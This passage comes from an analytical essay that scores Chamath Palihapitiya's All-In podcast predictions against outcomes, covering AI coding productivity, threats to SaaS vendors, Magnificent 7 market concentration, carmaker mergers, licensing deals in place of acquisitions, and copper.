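A hundredfold gain is much harder to reach than it sounds. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of an engineer's work and does it instantly, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). A tenfold gain therefore requires AI to take over 90 percent of the job, and a hundredfold gain requires 99 percent. The job includes finding out what the customer wants, checking the result and attending meetings. If those tasks take up half the week, instant programming only doubles output.

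Programmers are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards still thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that programmers from the first study now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 percent faster, though both estimates were also consistent with no change. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

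These experiments used tools that are now old, and they tested people working on one task at a time. Agents that work alone for long periods can do much better on suitable tasks. Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he used Claude, supervised by one engineer, to translate about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. No single engineer could translate nearly 50,000 lines a day by hand, so the tenfold claim looks too low for this kind of work.

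But the Bun rewrite was close to an ideal job for AI, because the old program defined what the new one should do and its tests could catch mistakes. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun.) A startup copying Salesforce would have neither the code nor the tests, and would have to work out from the outside how the product behaves. So 30 people may well do the work of 300 on some projects, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they could do the work of 3,000 across a whole company.

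### Why customers stay

The argument has run into the most trouble over whether customers would switch to a copy, even a perfect one. A company's sales software holds years of its records and connects to dozens of other systems, and the vendor is responsible for security and legal compliance. The investment firm Activant Capital argues that someone trying to recreate a $50,000-a-year product with a $20-a-month Claude subscription can quickly get a working prototype, but not the compliance, maintenance and constant updates. a16z's *Good News AI Will Eat Application Software* adds that some products are valuable because suppliers and clients already meet there, and free code doesn't change that. Both firms invest in software companies, so they have as much reason to argue this as Palihapitiya has to argue the opposite.

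Buyers' behavior is better evidence. Podcast Digest noted that Anthropic, which could presumably build its own customer database if any company could, advertised for a full-time Salesforce administrator. In May 2026 Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, said in *Why AI Isn't Killing SaaS Yet* that Ramp's data on business spending made talk of a "SaaSpocalypse" look overblown (Farley, Wiethe and Kharazian, 2026). Established vendors can also sell AI. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, put its AI agent business at $800 million in February 2026, up 170 percent in a year, according to StationLM (2026). That is only about 2 percent of Salesforce's revenue, so it doesn't prove the company is safe, but its customers are buying at least some of their AI from a vendor they already use.

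Finance chiefs haven't all behaved as Palihapitiya expected either. *Why AI will dwarf every tech revolution before it* (Spoken Goods, 2026) reports that finance chiefs at large companies were asking what the AI projects themselves would return, while technology chiefs pushed to adopt more. A finance chief who wants savings may prefer to use a cheap rival's quote to bargain with the current vendor. That would still reduce the vendor's profits, but it would be hard to see in a count of lost customers.

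Sacks described another risk to the vendors, which is that they stay in use but "become an old layer of the stack" with something new built on top, according to StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*. Employees would ask an AI agent for what they need, and the agent would fetch it from Salesforce. The customer would keep the database but might pay for fewer employee logins. This seems a more likely threat than the $10 copy, because it doesn't require a company to move its data.

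So far, AI has made some software far cheaper to write and investors much more nervous about the companies that sell it, but there is little sign that large customers are leaving those companies. In September 2024, Palihapitiya predicted that the change would come in 2029 at the earliest, and that may prove the more accurate date.

Palihapitiya's view of how companies will buy software has shifted in a way that helps the established vendors. According to Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Says AI Agents Will Undermine 'Bottoms Up' Software Strategy* (2026), he argued in August 2026 that selling to individual employees first, and to their company later, would fail in the age of AI agents, partly because companies worry about their secrets leaking. If he is right, a cheap rival will have to persuade senior executives to trust it with their data, which is the job of the expensive sales teams he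 had said add nothing to the product.

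## Big technology shares, carmakers and the forecasts for 2026

For 2025, Palihapitiya picked the Magnificent 7 as the biggest business loser. A year earlier he had recommended buying public technology shares, and their gains in 2024 had made the largest companies an even bigger part of the market.

He expected a drawdown (a fall from peak to low) worth trillions of dollars. He said the biggest companies made up close to 40 percent of the S&P 500 and that such concentration had tended to come before falls. His forecast was about share prices. He called the companies exceptional and did not argue that AI would disappoint.

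His figure of 40 percent is a little high for the Mag 7, which made up about 33.5 percent of the S&P 500 at the end of 2024. It fits the ten largest companies better. The index weights each company by its market value, so about $335 of every $1,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund then went into those seven companies.

The historical part of the argument is weaker. The ten largest companies made up about 27 percent of the index in 2000, just before technology shares crashed. But their share passed that level again in 2020, and the index nearly doubled between the middle of that year and the end of 2024. Goldman Sachs made a more careful version of the argument in October 2024, when it forecast that the S&P 500 would return only about 3 percent a year over the next decade, reasoning that very few companies keep growing fast once they are enormous. That may be true, but it is little help in predicting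 returns for any particular year.

### A fall of $5 trillion and a gain of $4 trillion

The seven companies were worth about $18 trillion when Palihapitiya made his forecast, so a 10 percent fall would cost shareholders roughly $2 trillion. The values below are each company's closing share price multiplied by its number of shares.

| Date | Combined value of the Mag 7 | Share of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
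| 31 December 2024 | $17.6 trillion | 33.5% |
| Early January 2025 | $18.2 trillion | about 33% |
| 8 April 2025 | $13.2 trillion | just under 30% |
| 31 December 2025 | $21.5 trillion | about 35% |

The group lost about $5 trillion, or 27 percent, between early January and 8 April 2025, but ended the year worth about $4 trillion more than at the start, a gain of 22 percent. The forecast came true easily if it referred to the largest fall during the year, but failed if it referred to the change over the whole year.

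Palihapitiya's word was "drawdown", which supports the first reading. But on that reading the forecast was close to a safe bet. The S&P 500's worst fall within a calendar year has averaged about 14 percent since 1980, according to J.P. Morgan, and the Mag 7 usually move more than the index. In the summer of 2024 they had lost nearly $3 trillion in four weeks and then recovered. A listener would also expect the "biggest business loser" of a year to finish it worse off. He deserves some credit for the size of the fall, which was much larger than usual, but anyone who sold in January and didn't buy back in the spring missed a large gain.

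The causes had little to do with concentration. In late January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. That episode is more relevant to Palihapitiya's argument that AI models converge. The larger fall came in early April, after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country.

Concentration did make the fall worse for people who held the whole index. From the end of December to 8 April, the index fell about 15 percent. The seven fell 25 percent, and since they were a third of the index, they accounted for more than 8 of those 15 points. The other companies fell about 10 percent on average. The part of his argument that 2025 supports best is that a fund holding 500 companies can offer much less protection than investors might expect from that number.

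### Below 30 percent of the index

Palihapitiya also made a "super prediction", one of the forecasts that the show planned to put on Polymarket. He said the "Mag 8" would shrink to less than 30 percent of the S&P 500. This was a more demanding claim than the drawdown, because the largest companies' weight in the index doesn't change if every stock falls by the same percentage. For the seven companies to go from 33.5 to 30 percent, they had to lose about 15 percent relative to the rest of the market.

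Polymarket's contract covered only seven companies. According to Struct's *magnificent 7 shrinks below 30 of sp 500 in 2025*, it would pay out if their combined weight closed below 30 percent on any single trading day in 2025. The last trades were at 99.9 cents for Yes, and Orrery's *The market moved* has the price at 100 cents, so traders had no real doubt that the condition had been met. This agrees with the table, where the weight was just under 30 percent in April. A companion contract asked whether the weight would fall below 25 percent, which would have required a relative loss of about a third. Struct's *magnificent 7 less than 25 of sp 500 in 2025* shows No trading at 99.9 cents.

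The missing eighth company probably decided the result. At the time, "Mag 8" usually meant the Magnificent Seven plus Broadcom, a chip designer that had passed $1 trillion in value a few weeks before the episode. Broadcom was about 2.2 percent of the index, so the eight started near 35.7 percent and had to fall about 23 percent relative to the rest of the index to reach his threshold. Broadcom's shares fell by about a third by early April, but the company was still roughly 1.7 percent of the index. That puts the eight at about 31 percent, slightly above his threshold.

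So Palihapitiya won the contract, but if he meant Broadcom, his on-air forecast narrowly missed. Either way, the drop was brief. The seven had a larger share in December than at the start of the year, so if he meant that the market would become less dependent on a few companies, he was wrong by then.

The seven have since become a poor measure of how much the market depends on big technology companies, because two other very large companies have gone public. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and ended its first day worth between $2.0 and $2.5 trillion, judging by the Polymarket prices in Struct's *will the sp 500 index lose at least 2 on any day*. Anthropic listed in November. Palihapitiya's worry about concentration therefore applies at least as well in late 2026 as when he raised it, although acting on it in January 2025 would have been expensive.

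### Calacanis's opposite pick

In the same episode, Calacanis picked the Mag 7 as the best-performing asset of 2025. He expected these companies to become more profitable by using AI internally, which would let them do more work with fewer people.

The group rose about 22 percent, compared with 16 percent for the S&P 500, but it was far from the best asset of the year. In the January 2026 review, the hosts mentioned Micron, which makes memory chips for AI systems and rose 230 percent, and Alibaba, which rose 85 percent, according to Video Highlight.

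His reasoning held up less well than his pick. Only two of the seven companies beat the index in 2025. Alphabet's shares gained about 65 percent and Nvidia's gained 39 percent, mostly because of what the companies sold. Nvidia's profits came from selling AI chips. Alphabet's search revenue kept growing, its cloud business sold computing to AI developers, and investors came to think its models were as good as OpenAI's. Internal savings may have helped, but Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also used AI internally, and their shares lagged the index.

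### Tesla, Honda and Nissan

Palihapitiya predicted that the biggest business deal of 2025 would be a wave of very large mergers among carmakers. He thought Tesla's self-driving software would expose how far behind traditional manufacturers were, and that they would have to merge to survive. Honda and Nissan had agreed in late December 2024 to negotiate a merger, which he took as the first sign. Baker cautioned that government support could hinder these mergers. Carmakers employ many people, so a government may keep a weak one alive rather than let market pressure force it to merge.

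The first sign disappeared within six weeks of the episode, when Honda and Nissan ended their merger talks on 13 February 2025 because Nissan refused to become a Honda subsidiary. No comparable merger of carmakers followed that year. In June, the Chinese government dropped an expected merger of two state-owned manufacturers, Changan and Dongfeng. Baker's caveat was sensible, but it doesn't explain the Honda case, which failed over who would be in control.

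Self-driving software was also only a small part of why Honda and Nissan were in talks. They wanted to share the cost of software and electric cars, but Nissan's urgent problem was that its profits had collapsed because of weak sales in the United States and China. Chinese makers of cheap electric cars were a more immediate threat to Nissan than Tesla was.

The argument also omits an easier option, which is to buy or license the software. A carmaker that can do this has much less reason to merge with another that also lacks the software. In April 2025, two months after the merger talks ended, Nissan announced that it would use driving software from Wayve, a British AI company, in cars from its 2027 financial year. Volkswagen had already agreed to invest up to $5.8 billion in a partnership with the electric-car maker Rivian, largely to get its software.

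Palihapitiya's own view of AI models also suggests that Tesla's lead shouldn't last. If several companies can train equally good models, several should be able to sell good driving software. He could reply that Tesla has driving data from millions of cars, which would fit the exception he made for companies with data nobody else has. That data may turn out to be a strong advantage, but it didn't hurt the older manufacturers in 2025. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June, with an employee in each car to supervise. Its deliveries fell by about 9 percent over the year. General Motors' shares rose by about half, while Tesla's rose 11 percent.

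According to Video Highlight, the hosts reviewed the deal category in January 2026 and counted their picks on consolidation and mergers as partly successful. That is fair for dealmaking in general, since 2025 was a very strong year for large mergers, but it is generous to Palihapitiya, who had named an industry, a cause and a first example and was wrong about all three.

### Licences instead of acquisitions

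After earlier predicting which companies would merge, Palihapitiya forecast for 2026 that companies would increasingly license each other's technology instead of buying each other, to get around regulators. Video Highlight's account of this forecast spells his name "Chimal", but he is the only person on the show it could mean.

In such a deal, the buyer pays a large sum for the right to use a company's technology and hires its founders and best engineers. The company stays formally independent and passes much of the money on to its shareholders. American law requires companies to report large acquisitions and wait for regulators to review them. An exclusive licence can count as an acquisition, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, because the seller could still license the same technology to others. According to Video Highlight, the hosts said that such deals were taxed less favourably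 than ordinary purchases but let the new staff start almost at once. By comparison, when the hosts recorded, Google was still waiting for European approval of its $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz, which it had announced in March 2025.

Two weeks before the episode, Nvidia had agreed to a deal of this kind with Groq, a chip company Palihapitiya had backed. The technology analyst Evans (2026) writes in *4 January 2026* that Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence, key staff moved to Nvidia and the investors got a payout. This Week in Startups' *2026 Starts with a bang* (2026), an episode of Calacanis's other podcast, called it "a major exit for Chamath", who had led an investment in Groq in 2017. By February, Groq's shareholders had received $7.6 billion, according to The Information (2026).

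The Groq deal gave Palihapitiya a good view of how these arrangements work, but his forecast is less impressive because it extended a pattern that listeners could already see. Microsoft had made a similar deal with the AI company Inflection in March 2024, and Google had made one with Character.AI that August, so the Groq deal was new mainly in its size.

"Increasingly" is also hard to score without a count of deals, and ordinary acquisitions haven't stopped. Evans notes that around the time of the Groq deal, Alphabet agreed to pay $4.75 billion for a company that supplies electricity systems to data centres, and Meta bought the Chinese-founded AI company Manus for reportedly more than $2 billion. The hosts cited the trouble over Manus's origins as a reason to prefer licences.

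They also discussed whether Apple, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon might spend over $50 billion on a developer such as Anthropic or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. One of them thought that buying Anthropic would mean at least three years of antitrust review, and that a deal this large might have to be structured as a licence. SpaceX acquired xAI in an ordinary merger in February 2026, and Anthropic went public. The SpaceX deal is weak evidence against Palihapitiya, because Musk controlled both companies and they barely competed. His forecast looks right about why a large technology company would choose a licence, but there is little evidence that licences have replaced acquisitions.

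### SpaceX, copper and economic growth

Palihapitiya's contrarian belief for 2026 was that SpaceX would merge into Tesla instead of going public, combining more of Musk's businesses. This became a forecast about AI only a month later, when SpaceX took over xAI. He was right that Musk wanted to consolidate, but he named the wrong pair of companies, and SpaceX went public in June.

Palihapitiya picked copper as his business winner. He expected demand from data centres, chips and weapons to far exceed supply, and the hosts dated the shortage to 2040. AI is a fairly small part of that case. The mining company BHP has estimated that data centres use about half a million tonnes of copper a year, less than 2 percent of world demand, and that their use could grow sixfold by 2050. Power grids, buildings and electric cars add much more to demand. Copper had risen by about 40 percent in 2025, so the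 price already reflected some of the expected shortage when he made the pick. He gave no price target, and a shortage forecast for 2040 can't be confirmed or refuted in 2026.

He was also the most optimistic host about the American economy. Summify lists his forecast for growth in 2026 as 5 to 6.2 percent, against 5 percent from Sacks and 4 to 5 percent from Calacanis and Friedberg. The hosts expected productivity gains from AI, tax cuts and lower interest rates to contribute to growth. Since 1984, the economy has grown by more than 5 percent only in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The government will publish its first full-year figure for 2026 in early 2027.
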